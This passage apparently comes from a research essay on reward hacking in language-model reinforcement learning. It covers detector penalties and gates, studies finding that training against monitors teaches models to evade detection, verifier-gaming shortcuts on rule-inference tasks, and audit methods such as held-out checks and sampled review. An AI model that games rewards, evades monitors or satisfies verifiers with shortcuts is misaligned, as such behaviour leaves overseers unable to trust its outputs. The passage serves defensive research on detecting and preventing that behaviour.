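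Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.10. It would also penalize honest solutions more heavily whenever the detector flagged them by mistake, and less accurate detectors were already associated with weaker coding performance.

A hard gate has the same weakness. If it catches 90% of shortcuts and scores them 0, but the ones it misses score 1, then a shortcut scores 0.1 on average. That is more than an honest attempt averages on any problem the model solves less than 10% of the time.

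Later work from the same project is less encouraging about detectors. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran each setting ten times instead of three. With an ordinary probe or a language-model judge as the detector, the policy still learned to hack in most runs. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as these realistic ones or better, even though the realistic ones had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated detectors made random errors, so the policy had no pattern to learn. Training against a detector can teach a model to avoid detection instead of giving up the behaviour.

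The probes may have performed differently because of their training data. The successful probe in the earlier write-up was trained on examples of this loophole, while the ordinary one in the later study was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from runs in which the model had already hacked, it suppressed the hacking, but a developer can train such a probe only after finding the shortcut. Adding easier problems to the training set also reduced hacking, as expected from the break-even calculation.

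One of their other tasks resembles a gate on invented facts. The model writes short biographies and earns reward for the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing, so it can increase its reward by inventing more facts. Some of the redesigned interventions brought hacking back to its level before training. The conference version had claimed a stronger result, with hacking falling from 70–100% to 0% on the biographies and the medical conversations.

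### Measuring usefulness and checking what passes

Scoring usefulness once an answer passes the gate reduces the incentive to pass with an empty answer, provided that the score is hard to game. The length score in the medical study reached its maximum at 80 characters, so it gave no incentive to write more than that. Rewarding answers that matched the reference worked better in the image study, where hacking fell by 5 to 17 percentage points. That version of the reward also changed the points for refusing, so the matching may not account for the whole fall.

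Developers also need a check that is never part of the reward. After all the fixes, 100% of the medical agent's claims were supported, according to the checker used to train it. Its BERTScore, which was not part of the reward, was 0.601, level with that of the agent trained with the small classifier. The coding experiments tested the model after training with different names for the evaluation function, to see whether it had only memorised one. They also measured its coding ability with the loophole closed.

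*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a way to build such a check for tasks that require inferring a rule. A model might infer from labelled examples that trains carrying red cars go east. It can instead list each train's direction, and a verifier that tests only those trains will accept the list. The second check applies the same output to a logically equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still holds but a list of labels does not. The paper found the shortcut in GPT-5 and Olmo3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which were not.

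In controlled training, using the ordinary verifier produced the shortcut, and using the second check eliminated it. Once a check is part of the reward, it is no longer independent evidence, so the developer needs another one. Repeatedly using a held-out check to choose settings or checkpoints also makes it less independent.

Verifiers can be audited before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the verifier directly for outputs it wrongly accepts, including tool calls in JSON. For code, the paper warns about verifiers that run only the visible tests or accept printed text as proof that a program works. Such an audit would not find every shortcut, since a policy in training can produce outputs that nobody thought to test.

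During training, a person or a separate judge can read a random sample of the outputs that pass the gate. If none of 100 sampled outputs is bad, the true rate of bad outputs among those that pass is probably below 3%, and if none of 300 is bad, it is probably below 1%. These bounds apply only to the policy that wrote the sampled outputs, so the developer has to repeat the audit as training continues. Answer length, the number of searches and the language of the output take almost no effort to track, and all three changed visibly in the medical study.

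Yao and colleagues suggest looking most closely at outputs whose reward has risen. They take the prompts on which the trained model receives more reward than the model it started from, and measure the share of its responses to those prompts that an independent judge classifies as hacking. They call this the newly rewarded failure rate. If it is higher than the rate over all prompts, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad outputs. This was true of both the smallest and the largest model, with and without answer matching, even though the reward curve alone would have looked like progress.
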